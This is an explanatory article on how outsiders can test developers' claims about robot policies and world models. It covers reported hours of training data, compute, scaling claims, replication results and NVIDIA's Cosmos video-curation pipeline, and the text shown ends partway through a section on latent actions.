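# How developers' claims about training robots and world models can be checked

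## What is being claimed, and what would count as checking it?

In robot learning, engineers train a neural network on recorded examples of physical tasks instead of programming each movement by hand. The field has taken much of its method from language models. Engineers train a large network broadly on a large dataset, then adapt it to particular tasks. Companies now present their models with figures for hours of recordings, computing time and success rates. Outsiders such as researchers, customers and regulators often have little else to go on. The meaning of a figure depends on the kind of model it describes and on how that model learned.

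### Policies, world models and world-action models

A robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images, readings from the robot's joints and often a written instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, writes the policy as π(A | o), where o is everything the robot observes at one moment, A is a short sequence of future actions, and π gives the probability of each possible A given o.

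Most policies learn by imitation, and *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer records the camera images and the state of the robot. For each moment of the recording, the model receives the camera and joint-sensor readings and predicts the next actions. The training program compares that prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. The roboticist Benjie Holson, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, says that training for one task takes hundreds of demonstrations. Developers build many policies on a model that has already learned from images and text. These policies are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

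A world model predicts how a scene will change. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) writes one step as p(y | o, a), the probability of the next observation or state y given the present observation o and an action a. Developers commonly train such models on video. The model sees some frames and predicts what follows, and the real footage supplies the answer, so nobody has to label it. Ordinary video has no record of the actions, however. *DreamDojo* describes a world model trained on 44,000 hours of egocentric video, filmed from a person's own viewpoint. In place of recorded actions, it uses "latent actions", compact codes that a network infers from the change between frames. A world model cannot run a robot by itself, because something else has to choose the actions.

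A world-action model predicts both the coming observations and the robot's actions from the current view and an instruction. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four designs. In the first, a video model generates video of the future and a second model infers the actions that would lead to it. In the second, the action model uses the video model's internal features without waiting for finished frames. In the third, a single model generates video and actions jointly. In the fourth, the model predicts video only as an extra training exercise. *MoWAM* (2026) describes one such model, Fast-WAM, which outputs actions but no video when in use, so a tester has no predicted future to inspect when the robot fails.

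The mixture also complicates any count of hours, because an hour of human video can't substitute for an hour of robot recordings, or the reverse. According to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), human video trains a model to predict, while robot recordings supply actions that a robot can execute.

### Five kinds of claim

The most prominent claims are about data. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that it had trained its world-action model DYNA-2 on over 1 million hours of egocentric human video. To test such a claim, an outsider needs to know what the company counted and whether it counted before or after discarding unusable footage.

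A claim about computing is a figure for the processor time or the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In *RoboSeed*, for example, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report using 174 hours of H200 GPU time to adapt an existing policy, LingBot-VLA 2.0, to a set of simulated tasks. They say this figure excludes set-up, the final export of the model and the original training of LingBot-VLA 2.0. Unless developers state what a figure excludes, readers cannot tell whether it covers only the final training run or the whole research programme.

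Developers also claim that results improve predictably with scale. They often express this as a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates error or success to the amount of data, model size or computing. Dyna claims in the headline of its release that DYNA-2 demonstrates the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". Such a claim extends beyond the experiments already done, and Dyna looks ahead to 10 million hours in the release.

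Performance claims are about what the trained robot can do. For example, the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoid robots that plug connectors into battery packs. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) include this example in their review of robot capabilities, and they caution that a task can look solved in a demonstration but prove brittle in deployment. Holson similarly notes that a robot that handles socks well might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock.

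Finally, a developer may claim that a simulated world is faithful to the real one, for instance that if policy A beats policy B in the world model, A will also beat B on a physical robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) examines such claims by pairing real attempts with simulated ones. A simulated video can look realistic and still end in the wrong outcome, so realistic video is not enough to support the claim.

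Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. For example, more hours of training data may not produce a better robot. According to Kadam and Parsa, tests on RT-1, an early robot policy, indicated that the variety of the data mattered more than its volume.

### Levels of evidence

The weakest evidence is a statement with no method given, such as a number in an interview or on a slide. An outsider can check whether the number is physically possible and whether it fits the company's other statements. CATL's 99% figure, as Rivière and Denain report it, is close to this level because they don't give the number of attempts.

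A press release has a date, fixed wording and a company's name on it. It also usually contains enough numbers to check some of them against each other. Dyna equates its million hours with roughly 170 years of waking experience, which works out at 16 hours a day, so the two figures agree. This is a very weak test, because both figures could rest on the same miscount. Dyna later issued a corrected version of the release, and readers can compare the two because the wording of each is fixed.

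With a technical report, an outsider can examine the method and compare the company's headline claim with its own results. The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* does this for DYNA-2. Most coverage had presented a rise in success from 20% to 80–90% as the scaling result, but in the technical report that rise is for a single manufacturing task, and the highest aggregate score over 14 tasks is 53%. An outsider can also check whether a report's figures agree. *UniWAM* (2026), which describes another world-action model, has a table with about 4,958 hours of robot data, but the text gives a total of about 4,363. The difference of 595 hours is exactly the size of one dataset that appears in the table but is missing from the list in the text. This is probably an editing slip, but nobody could have found it from the total alone. An outsider cannot tell from a report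 whether the experiments went as described, and Dyna designed, ran and scored its own tests.

Outsiders can check much more when a developer releases a model's weights, its learned parameters, because they can then run the model themselves. They can count its parameters, measure its speed and choose their own tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a separate work that shares its main title with Kadam and Parsa's survey, describes one such test. The experimenters adapted the open model OpenVLA to their own UR5e robot arm and found that it drifted off course or stalled. A simpler imitation-learning method failed in the same ways on the same arm, so the result is evidence against the whole set-up at least as much as against OpenVLA.

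A model's weights do not show how many hours of data it was trained on. Xiaomi (2026) claims to have trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of data, and links to a report, code and weights, but not to the dataset. People with suitable equipment can test how well the model works, but they have to take Xiaomi's word for the 100,000 hours.

If the developer also releases data and code, outsiders can count the hours, search for duplicates, look for test tasks that slipped into the training set, and try the training themselves. Developers often release only some of this material. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) released the code, base model and benchmark data for the first LingBot-VLA, but they did not list the 20,000 hours of recordings used to train the base model among the released materials.

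Repeating the training is also a much harder test than running the trained model. When Ma and colleagues ran the official weights of LingBot-VLA 2.0 in simulation, the policy succeeded in 4,486 of 5,000 attempts, or 89.7%. When they repeated the final stage of training themselves, starting from the same released base model, their version succeeded in 57.8%. Their run used 4.8 million training samples, compared with 51.2 million in the developers' recipe, so the shortfall may be due entirely to less training. Ma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause.

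Replication by outsiders is the strongest level of checking, and it can reproduce a result while still revealing problems with how that result was reported. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel, a small world model whose developers had reported that it reached about 87% of its goals in a toy environment of two rooms joined by a door. Training cost about six dollars a run. Whether the model worked at all depended on four settings that were missing from the released configuration files, and Singh had to find them in the source code. With those settings, the rebuilt model reached 94% of its goals. The developers had also published two conflicting test procedures, which differed in how far away the goal was and how many steps the model could take. The developers' own weights scored 84% under one and 14% under the other, a problem that a reader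 could not have discovered from the published 87% alone. These findings cover only one toy task, and the main scores are based on 50 attempts.

Replicating a result on a physical robot also requires a description of the hardware. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which one laboratory reports 82% success at folding cloth, and a second gets 61% with a different arm, gripper and camera position. The method may be fragile, or the second camera may be a few millimetres out of calibration. The paper proposes checking whether the two results' Wilson intervals overlap. A Wilson interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the observed count, so whether the two overlap depends heavily on the number of attempts. With 20 attempts each, the 95% intervals would be about 61–93% and 40–79%, which overlap, so the second result would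 count as a replication. With 100 attempts each, the intervals would narrow to about 73–88% and 51–70% and no longer overlap, so the second result would not count as a replication.

### Why these claims are harder to check than claims about language models

Language models train on text from a shared supply, and outsiders can collect much of the same material. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of usable text exist, and the largest language models train on tens of trillions. A claim about the amount of training text can therefore be compared with a known upper limit. Robotics has no equivalent supply, but useful pools of data do exist. *UniWAM* combines ten named datasets into about 10,000 hours, and *NAT* (2026) draws 49,000 hours from 156 datasets, though that total includes simulation and recordings of human hands.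 Dyna claims a million hours, about twenty times the larger pool.

Much of the rest of the training data is private. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) used 4,000 hours of public robot data and 6,000 hours from its developers' own robots, and Kadam and Parsa find that most industrial models train mainly on in-house data. They also complain that papers report data in incompatible units and that some give no quantity at all. RT-1 was trained on 130,000 episodes, the policy π0 on about 10,000 hours, and GR-2, another policy, on 38 million video clips. Nobody can rank these amounts without knowing how long an episode or a clip lasts.

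Physical trials are slow as well. A language model can run through a benchmark unattended, but a robot needs someone to set up the scene, watch for accidents and put everything back. A failed attempt may also break something. *GigaWorld-1* cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts in the evaluation of OpenVLA, or 2.4 minutes each. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with standardised resets, reports 180 attempts in 202 minutes, a little over a minute each.

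At those speeds, a serious test of a 99% claim is laborious but possible. A robot whose true success rate is 99% or lower has less than a 5% chance of succeeding 300 times in a row, so doing so would be good evidence that the rate is higher. The 300 attempts would take about 6 to 12 hours for one task on one robot, if nothing goes wrong. After a single failure, the test would need many more attempts, and checking a claim of general ability would require repeating the test over many tasks.

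More attempts on the same robot cannot remove differences between laboratories. *X2Real* (2026) names hardware, surroundings and test procedure as obstacles to reproducing results elsewhere. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) is a test on a set of low-cost arms. Its released software reproduces well, but each task ran at only one station, so it is unknown whether the scores would hold at another.

The remaining obstacle is secrecy, which affects other areas of AI too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades large AI developers on disclosure, found that their average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that training data and computing were among the subjects they disclosed least about. Outsiders can usually still send questions to a closed language model and score the answers, but they can rarely test a closed robot policy unless the company supplies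 a robot running it. Dyna has released no weights, code or data for DYNA-2. It took 27 of its 39 held-out test tasks from a public dataset, so another group could set up those tasks, but it would have to use its own model.

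## What does an hour of robot training data contain?

Developers usually state the size of a robot dataset in hours of recording. They collect these recordings in three main ways: a person steers a robot, does the task with a sensor-equipped gripper or glove, or wears a camera while working. All three produce video, but they differ in how much they record about movement, which a policy has to reproduce, and in how cheaply a company can collect more.

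### Robots, grippers and head cameras

Teleoperation gives the fullest record. Wu and colleagues trained the first LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation data from nine models of two-armed robot. Operators controlled one model with virtual-reality equipment and another by moving a matching pair of arms that the robot copied. Each robot typically carried three cameras. Its own sensors also measured the state of its arms and grippers, so nobody had to guess how it moved. For a pair of Franka arms, the computer logged 16 numbers at each instant, seven for each arm and one for each gripper.

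Such logs can still be wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Foundation to Application* how they checked the data for the successor model, LingBot-VLA 2.0. Software drew the robot over the video using the logged positions. Human reviewers then looked for samples where the drawing didn't match the real arm, and the team removed them.

Every hour of teleoperation occupies a robot as well as a person. Xiaomi calls the method slow and costly, and adds that the recordings tend to cover a narrow range of tasks and places.

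A person can demonstrate a task without a robot by using a handheld gripper, often of a design called the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), while sensors record the view and the gripper's movement. Xiaomi collected its 100,000 hours with handheld grippers and head-mounted cameras in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. The gripper's path through space is close to a command that a robot could follow, but the recording contains no data on arm joints or motor commands. Xiaomi therefore added about 10,000 hours of post-training data. More than 7,200 hours came from its own robots, over 1,000 from grippers, and the rest from public robot datasets.

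The robotics company Generalist uses a similar method on a larger scale. It reported 270,000 hours of data in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a post from November 2025. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, a news article about the next model, describes the recording devices as wearable pincers called "data hands". Other developers use gloves, which can record the movement of individual fingers. For example, *WLA³* (2026) lists 1,818 hours from exoskeleton gloves.

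Egocentric video is the easiest to collect and contains the least information about movement. Developers have to estimate the positions of the hands, as Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) did for 20,854 hours of video in *EgoScale*. Their software estimated how the head camera moved, located 21 points on each hand, and converted those points into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. They describe the estimates as noisy, and to compensate they used 829 hours from EgoDex, a public dataset recorded with Apple Vision Pro headsets, which track wrists and fingers accurately. After this pretraining, they used a much smaller set of matched recordings: about 50 hours of people wearing gloves and trackers, and 4 hours of a robot doing similar tasks.

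Some video doesn't yield a usable estimate of how the hands moved. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese retailer JD trained on more than 53,000 hours of human video. Software scores each recovered hand movement for reliability, using criteria such as whether the hand is visible and whether its path is consistent over time. The developers teach the model actions from the reliable clips and use the unreliable ones only to teach it how scenes change. The total therefore includes hours without usable actions.

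DYNA-2 learned from inferred actions, although Dyna Robotics presents it as trained on pure video in place of scarce action data. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the company added "pseudo-action" labels to the video, deriving them from wrist positions and grasps.

Developers more often rank these methods by cost than publish a price per hour. The equipment for egocentric video can be very cheap. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* mentions Ego-OSCAR, an open design for a head-mounted camera rig with less than $200 of parts. Over 1,000 hours of use, the parts would cost less than 20 cents an hour, so wages would be the main expense. If a company paid people $10 for each recorded hour (a figure chosen only for illustration), a million hours would cost $10 million. It might pay much less by filming people at jobs they already do. An hour of teleoperation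 requires the same wage plus a robot, and the operator gets less done. Generalist says teleoperation is slow because of delays, poor visibility and the operator's inability to feel forces.

### The reported totals

Many developers now combine these sources. *Gravis* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 370,000 hours of data, of which roughly 267,000 are egocentric video, 82,000 come from handheld grippers and 22,000 from robots. Others rely mostly on human video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 50,000 hours with matching hand movements, and *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes one pretrained on 7,831 hours. ACE Robotics (2026) announced that its world-action model Kairos 3.2 used 200,000 hours.

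The table lists the hours that developers report for each source. A dash means that the total they give does not include that source.

| Model | Reported by | Robots | Grippers and wearables | Egocentric video | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 (Nov 2025) | Generalist | – | 270,000 | – | First described as coming from "devices and robots" |
| LingBot-VLA (Jan 2026) | Wu and colleagues | about 20,000 | – | – | Nine robot models |
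| EgoScale (Feb 2026) | Zheng and colleagues | 4 | about 50 | 20,854 | Robot and glove data added after pretraining |
| DreamDojo (Feb 2026) | *DreamDojo* | – | – | 44,000 | World model, not a policy |
| GEN-1 (Apr 2026) | Generalist | about 1 per task | over 500,000 | – | Robot data added after pretraining |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 (Jul 2026) | Wu and colleagues | 50,000 | – | 10,000 | After filtering |
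| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (Jul 2026) | Xiaomi | over 7,200 | over 100,000 | – | Robot data added after pretraining; public robot data extra |
| JoyAI-RA 0.5 (Aug 2026) | *JoyAI-RA 0.5* | over 8,000 | – | over 53,000 | Also over 11,000 simulated hours |
| DYNA-2 (Aug 2026) | Dyna Robotics | – | – | over 1,000,000 | A few hours of robot data added per task |
| Gravis (Nov 2026) | Huang and colleagues | 22,000 | 82,000 | 267,000 | Before removal of invalid actions |
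| Open-HumanWAM (Nov 2026) | *Open-HumanWAM* | – | – | 50,000 | After curation |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 (Nov 2026) | *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | – | – | 7,831 | Robot and simulated data extra |
| Kairos 3.2 (Dec 2026) | ACE Robotics | – | – | 200,000 | Robot data added after pretraining |

These totals overlap because developers use the same public datasets. EgoDex is part of the training data for EgoScale, JoyAI-RA 0.5 and the model in *UniWAM*. EgoScale and *UniWAM* both give its length as 829 hours. Anyone can check that figure by downloading the dataset, but outsiders can't check the totals that Xiaomi and Dyna report.

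Developers also classify the same data differently. *UniWAM* counts about 1,600 hours from the InternData-A1 dataset as robot data, while *JoyAI-RA 0.5* lists the same dataset under simulation. If the simulation label is right, roughly a third of the robot hours in *UniWAM* did not come from a physical robot.

Dataset names can mislead too, because the number in a name doesn't show how many hours a model was trained on. *WLA³* lists 2,110 hours from Hy-UMI-10K and 1,059 hours from Xperience-10M. The developers of JoyAI-RA 0.5 used a public dataset named Egocentric-100K, but they can't have used 100,000 hours of it, because their human video totals little more than 50,000 hours, and over 20,000 of those are their own.

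Le Fil Robotique's *Kairos 3.2* (2026) repeats the figure of 200,000 hours for Kairos 3.2, but it is a machine-written summary of the developers' own paper, so it adds no independent support. ACE Robotics also reports more than 2.29 billion "hierarchical action instructions", which averages about three per second over 200,000 hours of video. People could hardly have written so many, so software probably produced them, with several labels at different levels of detail covering the same moment.

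### What Generalist's 270,000 hours were

In its November 2025 post, Generalist described the 270,000 hours as "real-world manipulation trajectories". It wrote that the work used thousands of "data collection devices and robots", referred to its "robot data operations", and plotted the total against the sizes of other large robotics datasets. A reader could easily have concluded that robots recorded much of the data.

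Five months later, Generalist wrote in its announcement of GEN-1 that it had trained the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 "without any robot data". The data came from low-cost devices that people wore.

The two posts do not strictly contradict each other. The earlier post's words about robots describe the company's data collection network, and the robots in that network may have supplied only the data for adapting the model to particular tasks. Generalist may also have used the word "robot" loosely. In the April post, it mentions shipping thousands of "robot hands" to new regions to record unfamiliar activities, and these may well be the wearable pincers.

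The later statement nevertheless means that the 270,000 hours are comparable to Xiaomi's gripper recordings, not to the 20,000 teleoperated hours behind LingBot-VLA. Generalist's data contains no joint readings or motor commands from robots, so the model has to learn afterwards how each robot moves. Generalist says that GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each reported task. The 270,000-hour total is less impressive when compared with datasets collected on robots. It is also easier to believe, because a company can hand out thousands of wearable devices far more cheaply than it can buy and staff thousands of robots.

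Generalist has since stopped giving a total. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes human demonstrations recorded with a pair of handheld grippers and says that pretraining used no simulated data. It mentions a search over 1,891,392 "scenes" but doesn't give the length of a scene, so readers can't convert that figure into hours.

### Testing the figures against each other

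Generalist has published enough numbers for some simple checks. In November 2025 it reported collecting over 10,000 new hours a week. At 10,000 hours a week, its total would have grown from 270,000 hours to 480,000 in the roughly 21 weeks before the GEN-1 announcement. The company reported "over half a million". To reach 500,000, it would have needed to average about 11,000 hours a week, which fits its statement that collection was speeding up.

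The weekly rate is also feasible. A group of 250 people, each recording for 40 hours a week, could produce 10,000 hours. With 2,000 devices in use, each would need to record for five hours a week.

Generalist also wrote that its system could absorb 6.85 years of experience per day of training. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is almost exactly 60,000 hours a day, and Generalist probably converted that round number into years. These are years of 24-hour days, unlike Dyna's years of waking experience. At that speed, one pass through the 270,000 hours would take 4.5 days, and a week's new recordings would take about four hours.

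That schedule is plausible, but it is not evidence of the dataset's size. A company with 1,000 hours of recordings could process them 60 times a day on the same equipment and truthfully report the same speed.

The storage figure is even weaker evidence. Generalist wrote that it had compressed "dozens of Petabytes" of data. If that means 30 petabytes, each of the 270,000 hours takes up about 111 gigabytes. That is reasonable for recordings before compression, since an uncompressed colour video of 640 by 480 pixels, at 30 frames a second, takes about 100 gigabytes an hour. But compressed high-definition video may need only about 5 gigabytes an hour, and uncompressed full high-definition video needs about 670. With one camera, 30 petabytes could therefore hold from 45,000 to 6 million hours.

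Sending the recordings to a data centre is demanding but possible. At 111 gigabytes per hour of recording, uploading 10,000 hours a week would require an average of nearly 15 gigabits per second across all sites. Generalist says it built upload machines and had dedicated internet lines laid, which a company moving that much data might need to do.

These checks show that the company's statements are consistent with each other and that none is physically absurd. Invented or careless numbers might well have failed them. But the checks cannot establish that the recordings exist, and they would miss any error that affects all the figures equally. For example, if Generalist counted the left and right grippers as separate recordings, the true totals would be 135,000 hours in November and about 250,000 in April, with growth of 5,000 hours a week and training at 30,000 hours a day. These hour figures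 would be just as consistent with each other. Nothing suggests that Generalist counted this way, but only examining the recordings or the counting method could rule it out.

### Why equal hours can be unequal data

Counting hours before discarding data, rather than after, can nearly double a developer's total. For LingBot-VLA 2.0, Wu and colleagues collected about 90,000 hours from robots and kept 50,000. They also collected about 20,000 hours of egocentric video and kept 10,000. They report the 60,000 hours they kept, but they could also have accurately reported collecting about 110,000.

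Filtering does not remove every useless minute either. One rule for LingBot-VLA 2.0 discards an episode if the robot is almost motionless for more than 95% of it. An episode with 90% idle time would pass, although the team also labels idle stretches and leaves them out of training. For human video, a clip needs a usable hand position in only 20% of its frames, so an hour of accepted video could contain as little as 12 minutes with usable hand positions. Wu and colleagues cut motionless frames from the start and end of each recording for the first LingBot-VLA, while Xiaomi removed idle segments from within its post-training recordings.

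Developers may remove failed attempts from their training data. Wu and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations of each task on which they tested the first LingBot-VLA, and kept the best 130, judged partly on whether the operator had completed the task. A policy that imitates failures may learn to fail, but a world model needs some failures, or it will have little basis for predicting what happens when a robot drops a cup.

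Counting each camera's video separately can inflate a total further. If three cameras film a robot for an hour, they record three hours of video but only one hour of experience. Counting by camera would turn the 20,000 hours used to train the first LingBot-VLA into roughly 60,000. *Gravis* avoids this by counting only the main view of each episode. When developers count time steps instead of hours, the total also depends on the sampling rate. In the data for LingBot-VLA 2.0, most robots have 30 steps a second but two Galaxea models have 15, so an hour from either Galaxea model contributes half as many steps.

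Datasets also differ in how much they repeat the same tasks. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the in-house data for an earlier Xiaomi model consisted of 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels, an average of 369 hours per task. EgoScale covers 6,015 tasks in 20,854 hours, an average of about three and a half hours per task, with 43,237 objects in 9,869 scenes. The Xiaomi recordings may be better for learning to fold a towel, but a robot can learn little from them about opening a jar.

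Even counts of tasks are hard to compare, because developers divide up activity differently. EgoLive, the in-house video collection behind JoyAI-RA 0.5, has over 20,000 hours in more than 600 "task scenarios", or about 33 hours per scenario. The same collection has 2,662 categories of action, which average less than eight hours each. JoyAI-RA 0.5 also describes a more direct attempt to measure repetition, using software that groups episodes that look alike, compares their quality, and removes the redundant and poor ones while keeping unusual examples. This filtering reduces the hours but may remove very little that a model could learn from.

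When developers report the number of recordings as well as the hours, readers can calculate the average length and spot oddities. EgoScale's matched data covers 344 tasks, with about 30 human recordings and five robot recordings per task. That makes about 10,300 human recordings in 50 hours, an average of 17 seconds each, and about 1,720 robot recordings in 4 hours, an average of 8 seconds each. The robot recordings are about half as long, although one would expect the robot to be slower than a person. The team may have trimmed the robot recordings more closely or rounded the counts, but a reader given only the total hours would not see the discrepancy.

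The number of hours in a dataset can also differ from the number a model trains on. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* compares models trained on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its human video. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the model with a quarter of the video went through each hour about four times as often as the model with all of it. Xiaomi drew 85% of its post-training samples from its own robots, though those robots supplied only about 72% of the hours.

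Generalist's own experiments are another reason not to judge a dataset by its length. The company pretrained models on eight datasets from three outside suppliers, which it calls Partners A, B and C. It divided the data into recordings of specific tasks (Class 1), recordings in which people could do anything (Class 3), and recordings in between (Class 2). It then adapted each model to ten sets of tasks and measured how far the predicted actions were from the recorded ones.

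For Partner A, combining Classes 2 and 3 gave an error about 3% higher than using either class alone, across all three groups of tasks: dexterity, practical applications and generalisation. But the combined data did better than either class alone on reverse KL divergence, which is low when the actions a model outputs are likely given the recorded data. Generalist suggests that models with higher error but lower reverse KL divergence may be better suited to later training by trial and error. The best dataset therefore depends on what the developer plans to do next.

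The company also compared two Class 2 datasets from the same supplier, Partner B, labelled "Objs" and "Skills", apparently for objects and skills. In the dexterity tests, the error was about 4% higher with the objects data than with the skills data. These differences in prediction error are small, and Generalist reports no repeated runs to show how much of them is due to chance. It concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but it does not state how many hours any of the eight datasets contained.

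## What data goes into a world-simulation model?

World models can learn from almost any footage of physical events, including ordinary internet video, so their developers can start with much larger collections than the developers of robot policies. World-model developers also discard much more data. The chip company NVIDIA described this process for its first Cosmos models in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025).

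### From raw video to tokens

NVIDIA began with about 20 million hours of video, some proprietary and some from the public internet, at resolutions from 720p to 4K. It gives a percentage for each subject in its training videos but doesn't say whether these are shares of hours or of clips. The largest category is nature (20%), followed by hand movements and object handling (16%), navigation through spaces (16%), driving (11%) and first-person video (8%). Another 4% is computer-rendered, although NVIDIA described all 20 million hours as "real-world" data in a launch post.

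The first step is to cut each video wherever the shot changes. Otherwise, to use NVIDIA's example, a model could learn that a conversation in a New York kitchen sometimes turns into lions chasing zebra. NVIDIA compared four programs for finding these cuts and chose TransNetV2, a neural network that estimates how likely each frame is to be a transition. On the hardest test set, TransNetV2 found 77% of the cuts, and 69% of the cuts it reported were real, so some clips probably still contain a cut. NVIDIA discarded clips shorter than 2 seconds, split those longer than 60 seconds, and converted everything to one video format.

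NVIDIA then removed static clips and clips with abrupt camera shake. A second model scored each clip for blur, noise and bad exposure, and NVIDIA dropped the lowest-scoring 15%. It also set a minimum score for appearance, removed clips with a lot of added text, and excluded whole types of video, such as animation and video-game footage. Finally, it increased the share of human activity and reduced the share of landscapes.

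A vision-language model with 13 billion parameters then wrote the captions, using eight sampled frames at a time. The captions average 97 words. The model could caption 1.96 clips a second on one H100 GPU. At that rate, writing one caption for each of 100 million clips would take about 590 days on a single GPU, or 14 hours on a thousand.

To find duplicates, NVIDIA converted each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for clips with similar content. It sorted the embeddings into 10,000 clusters and compared clips only within a cluster. If 100 million clips were split equally among the clusters, this would take about 500 billion comparisons instead of 5,000 trillion. When clips matched, NVIDIA kept the one with the highest resolution. This step removed about 30% of the data. NVIDIA reports about 100 million clips for pretraining and about 10 million for fine-tuning.

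The last step converts the clips into tokens, the units the model processes. In the Cosmos diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise, one token covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels over eight frames. A clip of 121 frames at 1280 by 704 pixels becomes 56,320 tokens. At 24 frames a second, that is about 11,000 tokens per second of video.

NVIDIA's launch post gives a total of 9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours of video. That is 125,000 tokens per second of video, about 11 times the rate above. For this total, NVIDIA may have divided the video into smaller pieces, or counted tokens from repeated passes and several models. It is a separate question whether its computers could have processed that many tokens.

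### How much of the video survived?

The number of clips and the limits on their length are enough for a rough estimate of how much video was left.

| Average clip length | Total length of 100 million clips | Share of 20 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (the minimum) | 56,000 hours | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 278,000 hours | 1.4% |
| 30 seconds | 833,000 hours | 4.2% |
| 60 seconds (the maximum) | 1,670,000 hours | 8.3% |

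The estimate assumes that clips do not overlap and that NVIDIA counted them after removing duplicates. If it counted them before, every share falls by about 30%. The figure of 100 million is also round, and NVIDIA writes it elsewhere as 10⁸, so the true number could be well above or below it. Even so, at least nine-tenths of the raw video was probably not used to train the model.

The published removal rates explain only a small part of this loss. If the quality score removed 15% of the video and deduplication removed 30% of the rest, nearly 60% would remain. The other steps must have kept at most 14% of that, even if every clip lasted a full minute. NVIDIA gives no rates for these steps, which are the two-second minimum and the filters for motion, appearance, text and type of video, so an outsider can't tell which of them removed the most.

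In another announcement, NVIDIA states that its software lets developers process 20 million hours of video in 14 days on its Blackwell chips, which would be nearly 60,000 hours of video every hour. The statement describes what customers could do, not how NVIDIA prepared the Cosmos data, but it suggests that a collection of this size is manageable.

### What NVIDIA disclosed afterwards

NVIDIA reported 200 million curated clips for Cosmos-Predict2.5, released later in 2025. *Cosmos 3*, its June 2026 technical report on the current generation, says the pretraining data includes 347.7 million clips, selected from 3 billion source videos, and 767 million images, selected from 7.8 billion.

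The data section gives a more precise clip count than before, but it counts source videos instead of hours, so readers cannot compare the 3 billion videos with the earlier 20 million hours. NVIDIA kept an average of one clip for every 8.6 videos. Since a long video can yield many clips, most source videos probably contributed nothing.

The report contains enough information to calculate a minimum total length. NVIDIA found usable sound in 138.9 million clips, of which 62.5 million are shorter than 30 seconds. The other 76.4 million last at least 30 seconds each, or at least 637,000 hours in total. If clips in the first Cosmos dataset were similarly long, the share of video kept was closer to 4% than 1%, though the two collections may differ.

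NVIDIA also relaxed some of its standards. The raw video for the first models was at least 720p, but 30.8% of the Cosmos 3 clips are 480p. NVIDIA now labels clips with motion blur or added text and keeps them in the pretraining data. It also describes the video's origins more vaguely, citing "diverse data sources" without naming any for the main video collection.

It is much more specific about actions. Cosmos 3 learned from 61,300 hours of video with matching actions after its initial pretraining:

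- 41,300 hours of first-person video with hand positions, from a proprietary dataset
- 10,000 hours of driving from NVIDIA's own vehicle logs
- 5,400 hours of robot recordings, from public datasets
- 4,600 hours of ordinary video for which software estimated the camera's movement.

NVIDIA also breaks down the robot recordings by robot, so the figures can be checked against other sources. The largest part is 4,370 hours from the AgiBot dataset, but *DreamDojo*, another NVIDIA paper from four months earlier, lists AgiBot-World at 2,900 hours. NVIDIA may have used a later, larger release or counted more than one camera.

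NVIDIA also gives more specific token counts. It pretrained the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Nano on 31.05 trillion tokens and the 64-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Super on 17.86 trillion. The first figure is about 1/290 of the 9,000 trillion announced for the original models. Part of the difference comes from dividing video into fewer tokens. A second of 720p video now produces about 5,400 tokens, half as many as before, but adjusting for this still leaves a difference of more than 100 times.

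Outsiders can inspect some of this process. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact page from August 2026, says the video-curation software is open source, so anyone can run it on another collection and measure how much of the video it keeps. But they can't repeat the selection for Cosmos 3 without the same source videos, and the training datasets NVIDIA released with the report are synthetic.

### Learning actions from unlabelled video

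A model trained only on video learns what usually happens next. It may learn that a hand near a cup tends to pick it up, but a robot needs to predict what would happen if it pushed the cup instead. To learn that, the model needs training data that includes the action behind each change in the scene, which ordinary video doesn't record.

*DreamDojo* fills the gap with latent actions. An encoder network infers them by summarising the change between two consecutive frames in 32 numbers. A decoder must then reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Each colour frame is 320 by 240 pixels, or 230,400 values, so the encoder can't pass on a copy of the second frame. The decoder already has the background from the first frame, so the 32 numbers can describe what moved.

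If f₁ and f₂ are the frames and a is the latent action, training maximises the average of log p(f₂ | a, f₁), minus a penalty β·KL. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the second frame well. The penalty reduces how much detail the encoder puts into a, and the developers set its weight β to one millionth.

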